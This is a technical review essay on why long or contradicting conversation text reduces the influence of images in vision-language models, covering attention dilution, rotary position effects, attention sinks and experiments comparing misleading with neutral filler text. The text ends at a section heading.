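# How conversation text weakens the use of images in vision-language models, and what restores it

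## How does an image enter a conversation, and how is its influence measured?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images or video as input. Such models answer questions about photographs, read documents and charts, and are used in medical imaging, robotics and driving, though most people encounter them as chatbots that accept images. Most designs convert the image into a sequence of vectors, place it among the words of the conversation, and process both with one network. As the text gets longer, or when it contradicts the image, the model's answers often follow the text.

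Image captioning systems had this problem before chatbots did. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) found that the systems that invented more objects also tended to make the mistakes a text-only model would make, such as adding a fork to a plate of broccoli. Researchers call these inventions hallucinations, meaning statements in the output that the image contradicts or does not support. A model's language prior is the answer it would favour from the text and its training, without the image.

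In a short example conversation, a user uploads a photo of a red bus and asks what it shows, and the model replies that it shows a red bus at a stop. The user asks what colour the bus is, and the model answers that it is red. The user then insists that the bus is blue. This last message is an assertive turn, which states something about the image as fact, whether true or false. If the model's answers have grounding, meaning that they depend on what the photo shows, the model should still answer that the bus is red.

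### From photograph to tokens

Many of the experiments on this problem use LLaVA, an open model from 2023, or its successor LLaVA-1.5. Both models first pass an image through CLIP, a vision encoder already trained to match images with captions. LLaVA-1.5 resizes the image to 336 by 336 pixels, and the encoder divides it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder turns each patch into a vector that also carries some information about the patch's surroundings, because the encoder mixes information between patches.

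The language model cannot use these vectors directly because its own word vectors have a different size and meaning, so a projector translates them. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the original LLaVA, whose projector is a single matrix $W$ that maps the encoder's vectors $Z$ to translated vectors $H = WZ$. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network for LLaVA-1.5. The translated vectors, called image tokens, represent patches of the photo and enter the language model alongside the text tokens.

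LLaVA's training conversations open with a system message, a block of standing instructions. The first user turn comes next and contains the image, placed randomly before or after the question. Everything after that turn is text. The bus photo therefore enters once, near the start of the conversation. By the time the user insists on blue, the text has grown, but the photo still takes up 576 tokens.

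That number is for LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-NeXT encodes an image in up to five pieces, which gives at most 2,880 tokens according to *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). InstructBLIP uses a component called the Q-Former to compress the image into 32 vectors (*Visual Funnel*, 2025), and Qwen2-VL uses a number of tokens that varies with image size. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) compares eleven open models that differ even more. Gemma-3 pools its image tokens to 256. Fuyu-8B has no vision encoder and projects raw patches straight into the language model, while Emu3 converts the image into discrete codes from the same vocabulary as its words.

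Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, like the earlier Flamingo, uses cross-attention. At certain layers, the text positions draw on image features outside the sequence, so the sequence itself contains no image tokens. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) points out that all the attention in a cross-attention head goes to the image by construction. The image's share is always 100%, however long the conversation, so attention shares measured in LLaVA-style models do not apply to this design.

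### Inside the language model

The language model in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers. Each token position has a vector, and every layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The attention step has many heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned weights.

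Within one head, each position produces a query, a key and a value, all computed from its residual stream. The weight that position $i$ puts on position $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ the key and $d$ the length of both. The function is a softmax, which makes every score positive and divides it by the total, so the weights sum to one. The head multiplies each value by its weight, sums the results, applies one more learned transformation and adds the output to the residual stream at position $i$. Because the weights sum to one, any attention to new text reduces the attention to other tokens, including those from the image.

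The sum in the formula runs only over positions up to $i$ because causal masking prevents a token from drawing on later tokens. So when the user writes that the bus is blue, the claim doesn't change the network's internal record of the photo at the 576 image positions. Any effect on the answer comes from later positions.

Information from the image can also reach the answer indirectly. The question tokens can pick up "red" from the image tokens in one layer, and the answer position can pick it up from the question tokens in a later layer. At the last position, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every candidate next token, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

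### Three meanings of "the text drowns out the image"

Saying that text "weakens the use of images" can mean that image tokens get less attention, that changing the image changes the output less, or that the model follows the text when text and image disagree. Papers switch between these meanings, though any one of them can be true without the others.

When the model gets the second question about the bus, the conversation already contains the words "red bus" from its first reply. If a grey rectangle replaces the photo and the text stays the same, the model may well still answer "red". The image then has little effect on the output, even though the text and the photo agree and the answer is correct.

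Suppose that in the assertive turn, the model prefers "blue" to "red" by five logits without the photo and by only one with it. The photo has a large effect, shifting the preference four logits toward "red", but the model still prefers "blue".

A model can attend heavily to parts of an image that have little effect on its output. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that open models such as LLaVA-1.5-7B put heavy attention on a few image tokens, mostly in the background, whatever word they are processing. When the researchers cut those tokens off from the text, performance barely changed, but cutting off the same number of random image tokens lowered it substantially.

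Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) report the opposite pattern in *When Language Overrules*. They sorted questions from MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level problems with images, by how strongly LLaVA-1.5-7B favoured text tokens over image tokens, and then removed the images. Accuracy fell from 30% to 10% on the questions where the model favoured text most, and rose from 15% to 20% where it favoured text least. The model therefore relied most on the images that received the least attention per token. The result covers one model on one benchmark, and the round percentages suggest small groups, so the exact sizes of these changes are unreliable. It still shows that an image can receive little attention and yet influence the answer.

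A model can also attend to the right part of an image and still follow the text. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used images in which people had marked the region containing the answer. In models from four families, the deeper layers gave that region more attention than the rest of the image even when the answer was wrong. Some of the wrong answers were refusals or half-right, so not all of them show a model following the text. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) provides a clearer example, using altered pictures such as three-legged animals. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the correct details but still gave the memorised answer. That answer came from the model's training, whereas in the blue bus example the user supplies the conflicting answer in the conversation. Evidence about one kind of conflict may not apply to the other.

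### Measures of attention and influence

The most common measure is the image attention share, which is the sum of a token's attention weights on all image tokens. Papers compute it over different layers, so a reported share means little unless the layers are given. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) averages it over all layers, while *Focus Matters* (2026) defines it for a single layer and head and calls it the Visual Attention Ratio.

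Attention per token is the share of attention that a group of tokens receives, divided by the number of tokens in the group. *Balancing Efficiency and Efficacy* (2026) uses this measure because the number of image tokens stays fixed while the text grows. Wu and colleagues divide the average attention per text token by the average per image token and call the result the Modality Dominance Index. It is above 1 when the average text token receives more attention than the average image token.

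A ratio to a uniform baseline divides the attention that tokens receive by what they would receive if attention were spread evenly over the whole input. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues use a version called Relative Attention per Token, where 0.6 means that a token receives 60% of the average.

The table shows all three measures for LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the averages Wu and colleagues report for MMMU-Pro. The input had 576 image tokens and about 117 text tokens, so the image would get 83% of the attention if it were spread evenly across tokens. The last column is the image's actual share of attention divided by 83%.

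| Layers | Image attention share | Attention per image token | Attention per text token | Ratio to even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two | 0.825 | 0.0014 | 0.0023 | 0.99 |
| Middle two | 0.405 | 0.0007 | 0.0072 | 0.49 |
| Last two | 0.284 | 0.0005 | 0.0086 | 0.34 |

Here the measures all show the image losing attention in deeper layers, but in other cases they conflict. In the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which used 3,584 image tokens on the same benchmark, the image received 54% of the attention, but the average text token received 33 times as much as the average image token. That model can therefore be cited as evidence that either the image or the text dominates, depending on the measure. *Look on Demand* (2026) reports a similar split for LLaVA-1.6-7B, where text tokens get more attention each but image tokens get more in total in the early layers.

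The choice of layers can also change the result. Wu and colleagues conclude that the dominance of text usually grows with depth, but Liu and colleagues, in *Seeing but Not Believing*, report that deeper layers of the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, attend more to the image. Much of this disagreement is probably due to which layers each group examined. Wu's group looked at three pairs of layers, whereas Liu's looked at every layer and found little attention to the image around layers 6 to 11, then tight focus on the relevant region around layers 16 to 26.

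None of these numbers involves the output, so to measure the image's influence there, researchers remove the image and see what changes. Hoche and colleagues compute the next-token probabilities with and without the image and take the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them, a distance that is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. How the image is removed matters, because deleting its tokens also shortens the sequence. Replacing it with a blank grey picture avoids that, but the model may treat the replacement as a photo of something grey. When Vankadaru and DuTell used a grey picture as a check on three LLaVA models, nearly all the answers that had followed the image disappeared.

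When the image and the prior support different answers, Vankadaru and DuTell use the margin, which is the logit of the image's answer minus the logit of the prior's answer. In the bus conversation, the analogous margin is the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue". A positive margin means that the image's answer has the higher logit. The margin also shows how far apart the two logits are, so it reflects the image's influence even when the image's answer has the lower logit.

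### Tools for testing causes

Attention weights alone are not enough to determine what produces an answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews older studies of language models in which researchers drastically changed attention patterns without changing the predictions. Intervening in the network provides stronger evidence.

Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen tokens. The researcher adds minus infinity to the relevant scores before the softmax, which sets those weights to zero, and checks whether the output changes. The remaining weights still sum to one, so the blocked attention moves to other tokens. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) used this method on InternVL2-76B as it described photographs. When the generated words could not attend to the image tokens, the model still named many of the main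 objects, because the request tokens had already taken in information about them. When the request tokens could not attend to the image instead, the descriptions failed completely. In the bus example, the model could therefore still answer "red" even if the answer position put no attention on the photo.

Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another. A researcher could run the model on the photo of the red bus, run it again on the same photo with the bus recoloured blue, and copy the residual stream at one layer and position from the second run into the first. If the margin shifts towards "blue", that location carries the colour. The two photos should differ only in the bus's colour, because any other difference could also cause the shift.

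A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values, for instance to predict the colour of a vehicle from the residual stream. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in a form that is easy to read out, but the model may not use it. In the altered-picture experiments, for example, probes detected the relevant visual details in the encoder's output, yet the models still miscounted.

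### POPE and CHAIR

POPE is one of two hallucination tests that recur throughout this research. Li, Du and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). It consists of yes-or-no questions about objects that are in a photo and objects that are not. The absent objects are chosen at random, by how common they are, or by how often they appear alongside the objects present. Many models already score above 90% on both kinds of question, but Neuhaus and Hein rechecked the labels in *RePOPE* (2025) and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous.

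CHAIR, a metric from Rohrbach and colleagues, checks free-form captions against a list of 80 object types. It measures the fraction of mentioned objects that are not in the image and the fraction of captions that mention at least one such object. Scores depend heavily on the request. Li and colleagues found that 32.7% of LLaVA's captions contained an invented object when they asked for "a short caption", compared with 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description". *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks for detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

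Both tests put a single request to a single image. Neither includes a user who says that the bus is blue.

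## Why does more text lower the share of attention an image receives?

Part of the answer is arithmetic. Within one attention head, suppose that $n_v$ image tokens have a mean exponentiated score of $a$, and $n_t$ text tokens have a mean of $b$. The image tokens then add $n_v a$ to the bottom of the softmax and the text tokens add $n_t b$, so

$$\text{image attention share} = \frac{n_v a}{n_v a + n_t b}$$

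As a conversation grows, the number of text tokens, $n_t$, rises while the number of image tokens stays the same. The image's share of attention therefore falls unless the attention scores change to compensate. Researchers call this dilution. The table shows the calculated share for LLaVA-1.5, which uses 576 image tokens.

| Scores in the head | 100 text tokens | 2,000 text tokens | 32,768 text tokens |
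|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text equal ($a = b$) | 85% | 22% | 1.7% |
| Image a quarter of text ($a = b/4$) | 59% | 7% | 0.4% |
| One image token 10 points above all other tokens | 99.6% | 92% | 41% |

The last row shows how a head can avoid dilution. Because the softmax exponentiates scores, a token with a 10-point lead counts as much as about 22,000 ordinary tokens. If a head's query matched a patch of the red bus that well, 2,000 tokens of chat would barely reduce the patch's share of attention. A single image token needs a lead of about $\ln n$ to keep half of the attention against $n$ ordinary text tokens, which is 7.6 points for 2,000 tokens and 10.4 for 32,768. The lead only works if no text token matches the query equally well, and the word "red" in the model's earlier reply might.

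The formula is exact for a single head, but it predicts the image's share in a longer conversation only if $a$ and $b$ stay the same. In practice they seem to change a lot. In *Keep Images in Sight*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put up to 32,768 tokens of unrelated essays between an image and a question about it, then measured the image attention share at the last token of the prompt, averaged over layers. The share fell from 11.1% to 1.5% in a LLaVA model based on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 5.7% to 1.4% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

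These large drops are still much smaller than constant scores would produce. If the short prompt had about 100 text tokens, the essays made the text more than 300 times longer, yet LLaVA's image share fell only about sevenfold. Either the essay tokens scored far lower than the text already in the prompt, or some heads had scores so peaked that the added text changed their attention little.

### The text-dominance index

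Wu and colleagues define the Modality Dominance Index, $M$, as the attention per text token divided by the attention per image token. In a single head, $M$ equals $b/a$, so the image's share of attention is $n_v / (n_v + n_t M)$. For the last two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they report an index of 15.6 with about 117 text tokens, which gives a share of 24%. The measured share was 28%, and the two differ partly because the index averages over many heads and questions. With 2,000 text tokens and the same index, the share would be under 2%.

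In LLaVA-1.5-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, the index rose from between 1.9 and 9.3 in the first two layers to between 15.6 and 33.1 in the last two. It didn't always climb steadily, and in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model it reached 92 in the middle layers before dropping to 24. The figures for a fifth model, Kimi-VL, are inconsistent. The main results show its index rising from 2.3 to 28.4 with depth, but the attention averages in the appendix imply a fall from about 8.5 to 2.8.

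To test dilution, Wu and colleagues copied the non-text tokens in audio, time-series and graph models without changing the text. With ten copies, the index in the last layers rose from 1.2 to 8.7 for audio, from 3.5 to 16.3 for time series and from 0.2 to 1.35 for graphs. They attribute this to dilution. Dilution can change the index when it is averaged over heads, but not within a single head, where text and non-text weights have the same denominator, which cancels out. In a head that attends mostly to audio, the ten copies share the attention that one copy used to get, while a head that attends mostly to text hardly changes. The average audio token therefore loses more attention than the average text token.

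They also removed 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens, keeping the ones the vision encoder attended to most. The index in the last layers fell from 15.6 to 3.5, and accuracy on MMMU-Pro stayed about the same (33.2% before, 33.7% after). On average, each remaining image token received more attention relative to a text token. But only about 58 image tokens were left, so by the formula the image's total share of attention would have halved, from 24% to about 12%. A lower index doesn't necessarily mean the image gets more attention overall.

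### Must attention fall with length?

Chu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen Look Again*, state the decline as a theorem: attention to the image decreases as the model generates more text. Their proof uses mutual information in place of attention. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the image reduces uncertainty about the output. For a prompt $x$, an image $c$ and an output $y$, they approximate it as

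$$I(y; c \mid x) \approx \frac{L_c}{L_{\text{total}}}\, H(y \mid x, c)$$

where $L_c$ is the number of image tokens, $L_{\text{total}}$ counts all tokens including the output, and $H$ is the entropy of the output, a measure of its uncertainty. The fraction shrinks as the output grows, and they conclude that attention to the image must shrink too.

The approximation assumes that every token contributes about equally, which in the dilution formula means that $a = b$ however long the text gets. A head with sharply peaked scores violates that assumption, so the theorem doesn't prove that attention has to fall.

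The entropy term $H$ is also a problem because it covers the whole output and grows with it. With 576 image tokens, a prompt of 100 tokens and one bit of uncertainty per generated token, the right-hand side rises from 74 bits after 100 generated tokens to 344 bits after 1,000. Mutual information between an image and a growing text can't fall in any case, since the full text contains everything that its opening does. The average per generated token does fall under the equal-contribution assumption, from 0.74 to 0.34 bits. Chu and colleagues also measured declining attention to image tokens on 500 photographs, and that measurement doesn't depend on the theorem.

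### Does distance matter as well as number?

In the dilution formula, it makes no difference where the text is. Most current models, however, build position into the scores through rotary position encoding, or RoPE. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs turn quickly and others slowly. When the model compares a query at position $m$ with a key at position $n$, only the difference between the two rotations matters:

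$$s_{m,n} = \frac{q_m^\top R_{n-m}\, k_n}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $q_m$ and $k_n$ are the vectors before rotation and $R_{n-m}$ is the rotation for the distance between them. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Sequential Distance* that this encoding weakens attention to an image as more conversation text follows it. They rely on an upper bound on the score from the original work on RoPE. This bound falls as distance grows because the rotations at different speeds increasingly cancel out.

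The attention score need not fall when its upper bound does. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Round and Round We Go!* that for any query and any distance, there is a key whose attention is highest at exactly that distance. They also prove that if queries and keys are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution, the expected score doesn't depend on distance. The score decays when a query and a key start out aligned, because rotation then moves them out of alignment, but rotation can also align a pair that starts out misaligned. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a trained model neglects distant images.

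An early experiment compared parts of an image at different distances from the question. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2024) trained two LLaVA-style models. One read the image patches from top left to bottom right, which put the bottom of the image closest to the question, and the other read them in reverse. The researchers pasted objects at different places on a template and asked whether each object was there. The first model did better with objects in the lower part of the image, and the second with objects in the upper part.

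This fits a distance effect, but because of causal masking, reversing the order also changes which patches can attend to which. Accuracy also didn't fall steadily with distance from the question. The first model gave 1,013 correct answers for the top-left corner and 1,563 for one position near the bottom, but it did worse again in the last row, which was closest to the question. The distances were also much shorter than those in a long conversation.

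Chen and colleagues tested longer distances by training models in which the rotary distance between the image and the text after it stays fixed. Their main models were based on Qwen2.5-3B. With 8,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the image and the question, the fixed-distance model averaged 48.8% accuracy over 19 benchmarks, compared with 44.7% for the ordinary version. It also kept more attention on the image as the text grew to 32,000 tokens, but that attention still declined, which they attributed to dilution.

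Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test by changing positions without adding any text. Using short prompts, they moved either the question's position numbers forward or the image keys' position numbers backward, by as much as a long passage would have. On TextVQA, a test of reading text in photos, a shift of 24,000 positions lowered the scores of all four models. LLaVA lost about six points with either shift. InternVL3-2B lost 8.5 points when the question's positions changed and 3.7 when the image keys' positions changed.

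Moving the question by 8,000 positions lowered InternVL3-2B's POPE score by 11.2 points, while moving the image keys lowered it by only 0.4. Moving the question also separates it from the other text in the prompt, so most of the 11.2-point drop may have little to do with the image.

In another test, the 32,000 tokens of text stayed the same and only the image's position changed. InternVL3-2B scored 79.6% on POPE with no added text, 70.6% with all the text before the image, and 50% with all of it between the image and the question. Both long prompts had the same number of text tokens competing for attention, so that number can't explain the difference between 70.6% and 50%. The difference can't be due entirely to rotary distance either, because an image that comes after the text can take in information from it.

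Xu and colleagues then rotated the stored image keys back to the distance they would have had in a short prompt, leaving all the text in place. Qwen2.5-VL-3B regained 34 of the 42 points it had lost on TextVQA, but none of the six models in that comparison fully recovered. Distance evidently causes some of the loss in these models, which have 2 to 8 billion parameters, but the amount varies a lot between them.

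### Attention sinks and training

Since the weights in a softmax sum to one, a head must distribute all of its attention even when no token is relevant. Trained models often put it on tokens with little content, called attention sinks. *CoMemo* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) averaged the attention of InternVL2 over 1,000 samples and found that the first token and the most recent ones received much more than those in the middle. An image near the start of a long chat falls in that middle range.

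An attention sink at the start of the conversation is present from the first reply, so it can explain why the image's share of attention is low but not why that share falls as text is added. The sink may even slow the fall. If it already takes most of the attention in a short prompt, extra text has to compete with that large fixed amount as well as with the image. This could be why LLaVA's image share fell only sevenfold in the experiment with the essays.

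Attention sinks could speed up the decline if new text adds more of them. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Far and Clearly*, report that punctuation marks and background patches also absorb more attention than their content warrants. Every extra sentence adds punctuation. They also blame RoPE for the fall in image attention they observed during generation, but dilution alone would produce the same decline.

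Some of the image's share of attention also goes to sinks. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (Fazli, Wei and Zhu, 2025) reports that when InstructBLIP described a completely black picture, fewer than 10% of the image tokens accounted for more than half of the image's influence on the output. The paper measures influence with relevancy maps, which trace each token's contribution through all the layers instead of reading attention from one layer.

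Training is another suspected cause. In the same InternVL2 analysis, the gradients, the signals that adjust a model during training, went mostly to tokens close to the one being predicted. *CoMemo* concludes that training teaches the model to attend to nearby tokens. This evidence is partly circular because gradients reach earlier tokens through attention, so a model that already attended mostly to nearby text would produce the same pattern. Wu and colleagues mention a broader explanation, that the language model learned from trillions of text tokens while the vision encoder learned from much less data. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

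### The decline while a model writes

A model's own output also counts as text, so the image can lose attention within a single reply. Min, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Summary-Guided Decoding*, observed this in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 5,000 photographs. The model's next-token probabilities also moved closer to what they would have been without the image, even for nouns. Fazli and colleagues used relevancy maps and found a similar decline in InstructBLIP, where the image contributed less to later words. It also contributed less to invented objects than to real ones.

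*IKOD* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest measurements, covering eight open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model described 500 photographs, using up to 512 tokens per description. The researchers divided every description into 20 equal parts and averaged the image's share of attention over all layers and heads. From the first part to the last, the share fell by 26% in InstructBLIP and by 53% to 80% in the other seven models. In LLaVA-1.5, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, more than 91% of heads attended less to the image near the end than at the beginning.

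Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution, since every new token adds a positive term to the softmax denominator. But token counts alone don't explain how the decline differs between models. InstructBLIP has only 32 image tokens, far fewer than the others. If all tokens had equal scores, growing the text from 20 to 120 tokens would cut the attention share of 32 image tokens by about two thirds, and that of 576 image tokens by only 14%. InstructBLIP should therefore have had the steepest decline, but it had the smallest. Differences in attention scores, attention sinks or caption length must outweigh the number of image tokens here.

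The same study used CHAIR to compare real and invented objects within each caption. Invented objects came later in all eight models, by 4.8 to 21.8 percentage points of the caption's length. They also received less image attention, but only by 0.1% to 9.7%. Invented objects may come later simply because a caption that starts with the obvious objects has mostly small or doubtful ones left to mention by the end.

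## Is it the length of the text or its content that does the harm?

A long conversation about a photo has more tokens than a short one, and it may also contain several claims about the photo, earlier mistakes by the model and irrelevant detail. If the user then insists that a bus in the photo is blue and the model gets the colour wrong, the length of the text may have diluted the image's influence, or a single sentence, such as the user's claim, may have misled the model.

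To separate length from content, an experiment must hold one fixed and vary the other. It might compare 200 words arguing that the bus is blue with 200 words about the weather, or use the same kind of text at several lengths. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) does both with language models that take no images. It uses three kinds of filler, ranging from worked solutions for similar maths problems to unrelated Wikipedia and news prose, each at 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

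Studies of vision-language models often don't control for text length. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) measures how much accuracy drops when attention knockout hides the image. Accuracy dropped when models reasoned step by step but not when they answered immediately. However, reasoning also makes the response longer, and the paper acknowledges that its comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of length.

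### A paragraph of neutral text

*Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) compares neutral and misleading text of equal length in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o. The models answered multiple-choice questions about images over several rounds, with a new paragraph in each round. Paragraphs that argued for a wrong option caused large drops in accuracy as early as the first round. With neutral paragraphs, which contained generic comments or instructions, accuracy stayed close to 100%. But both models started at 100%, so the neutral text could have narrowed the margin between the right answer and the others without changing any answers.

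Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten models on 5,500 questions about photos, documents, maths diagrams and web pages. They added a matching text that supported the right answer, a corrupted text that supported a wrong one, or an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The prompt warned that the text might be wrong. In one example, the photo shows a pizza with green pepper, the corrupted text is a single sentence about broccoli florets, and the irrelevant text is a paragraph about a Kentucky lawyer's education.

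To measure which source a model follows, Deng and colleagues asked it each question twice, once with only the image and once with only the text. They kept the questions where the two answers differed and asked them again with both. The text preference ratio is the share of these new answers that matched the text-only answer, leaving out any that matched neither. The table gives results in percent for VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday photos.

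| Model | Accuracy, no added text | Accuracy, corrupted text | Accuracy, irrelevant text | Text preference, corrupted | Text preference, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 71 | 79 | 27 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70 | 52 | 72 | 52 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet | 67 | 68 | 71 | 10 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku | 51 | 26 | 51 | 83 | 14 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79 | 29 | 79 | 86 | 5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 81 | 38 | 81 | 74 | 3 |
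| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83 | 43 | 80 | 68 | 3 |
| Phi-3.5 | 76 | 35 | 75 | 74 | 2 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76 | 49 | 77 | 59 | 9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86 | 51 | 84 | 29 | 1 |

Corrupted text lowered accuracy in every model except Claude Sonnet, by 8 to 51 points. Irrelevant passages changed accuracy by at most four points, even though they are much longer in the printed examples. At this scale, the text's content matters far more than its length. Qwen2-VL-7B lost 35 points even though its text preference ratio was only 29%, which is possible because the ratio excludes answers that match neither the image nor the text.

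The models also differed in how well they distinguished matching text from corrupted text. Claude Sonnet's text preference was 50% for matching text and 10% for corrupted text, whereas LLaVA-NeXT-7B's was about 86% for both.

Irrelevant text did more damage in some other tasks. Claude Haiku lost 12 points on questions about documents, and GPT-4o mini and LLaVA-NeXT-7B lost seven or eight points on maths. The largest losses came when the models had to name the brand behind a web page from a screenshot, with the Wikipedia sentences replacing the page's HTML that the prompt would normally include. All six open models lost 13 to 71 points, while the four proprietary ones lost about two at most.

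LLaVA-NeXT-7B fell from 79% to 16% on this task, with a text preference of 70%. Length is an unlikely explanation, since similar passages had barely affected its answers about photos. The prompt labelled the passage as HTML, which probably made it look like evidence about the page. A separate test on VQAv2 added passages that had nothing to do with the image. The models' text preference rose when these passages shared more words with the question, so filler that seems neutral can still mislead a model.

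### Black images as filler

In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) ran a matched-length test with images instead of text as distractors. They added up to five irrelevant images to each of 9,052 multiple-choice questions that needed only one image. In the control, they replaced every irrelevant image with a solid black one of the same size, which removed the content but kept the number and positions of the image tokens.

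Across three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, adding five irrelevant images lowered accuracy by 13.3 points on average, while adding five black images lowered it by 3.2. A single irrelevant image lowered it by 3.7 points, and a single black one by 0.9. Content therefore accounts for about three quarters of the loss, though the proportion varies by task. On questions about the sizes of simple objects, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 20.0 points with irrelevant images and 1.7 with black ones. On MIMIC, a counting test, it lost 5.2 points with irrelevant images and 4.0 with black ones, so most of the harm there came from length.

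The black images may understate the effect of length. They have as many tokens as the irrelevant images but probably receive different attention scores, so a black image may draw less attention away from the relevant image than ordinary text would.

Finding the right image was only part of the models' trouble. When the prompt specified which image to use, Qwen2.5-VL-7B regained 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had lost. About 10–15% of the attention from its question tokens went to images, and this changed little with more distractors. But the relevant image's share of that attention fell from 57–66% with one distractor to 23–39% with five.

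Huynh and colleagues then stopped the text after the images from attending to the distractors in layers 9 to 17. This corrected 47% of the answers that the five distractors had turned from right to wrong. This experiment can't show whether content or dilution caused those errors, because blocking attention to the distractors removes their content and also takes their tokens out of the softmax.

Blank images can do more harm in other settings. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), putting 16 worked examples before each question improved Qwen3-VL 32B's counting. When blank images replaced the examples, the model's accuracy at counting and at identifying colours and shapes was lower than with no examples. Context of the same length can therefore help or hurt, depending on its content.

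### Thousands of tokens of neutral text

The neutral paragraphs and Wikipedia passages are short compared with a long chat. Xu and colleagues used up to 32,768 tokens of essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham as filler, changing the length but keeping the kind of content the same. They chose the text independently of the questions, and for TextVQA they asked the same 500 questions at all seven lengths.

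At this scale, neutral text did serious harm, with InternVL3-2B losing nearly 30 points on POPE. An essay can distract a model, but it makes no claims about the photo, so the number of tokens and their distance from the image are more likely causes. This is consistent with the finding that neutral paragraphs are nearly harmless, because the essays were far longer and the models that lost most were small.

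The order of the text and image also had different effects in the two kinds of test. The essays did less harm to InternVL3-2B when they came before the image. In Phi-3.5, Deng and colleagues found that placing text before the image increased the model's preference for text, whether the text was matching, corrupted or irrelevant. The comparison is loose because the models and measures differ, but distance from the image can't explain both results.

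None of these experiments tests misleading text in a long context. Corrupted sentences were tested in short prompts, and the 32,768 tokens were all neutral. It is therefore unknown whether the claim that the bus is blue does more damage after a long chat than after a short one. *V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that brief false claims can be enough to do harm by themselves.

### Why invented objects come late in a reply

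The same confound applies to a model's own reply, since invented objects tend to appear late in long descriptions. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked whether length is the reason. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 describe 500 photos and recorded where each object was mentioned, as a fraction of the reply's length.

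They then changed the context in two ways. They either cropped each photo to a central square with about a third of the original area, or added two sentences describing the photo to the prompt and asked the model for further details. Both changes made the model mention invented objects earlier in its replies.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the model running out of objects it can recognise. A cropped photo contains fewer of them, and fewer are left to mention when the prompt already describes some. To keep its description complete without repeating itself, the model moves on sooner to objects it identifies with low confidence. They conclude that the higher risk of hallucination comes from a growing reliance on context to keep the reply coherent and complete, not from length itself.

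Cropping separates content from length better than adding sentences does, because LLaVA-1.5 turns a cropped photo into the same 576 tokens as a full one. Added sentences make the prompt longer as well as more informative. A further test, on only 50 photos, kept every prompt at four sentences and varied how much they described the image. More description again made invented details appear earlier.

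These results show that content affects when a model starts inventing objects. They don't rule out an effect of length, because the experiments never varied length while keeping the content fixed, and they measured where invented objects appeared rather than how many there were. The paper also describes context more cautiously as "one of the potential factors", which fits the evidence better.

In the same paper, an object's position in the reply was a better predictor of whether it was invented than the image attention share was. Position had an AUROC of about 71% in all three models, while the attention share had 45% in LLaVA-1.5, 57% in Qwen-VL-Chat and 64% in MiniGPT-4. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a random invented object above a random real one, so 50% is chance. If dilution were the main reason for late inventions, the attention share should have predicted them at least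 as well as position did.

### Distractors that lengthen the reasoning

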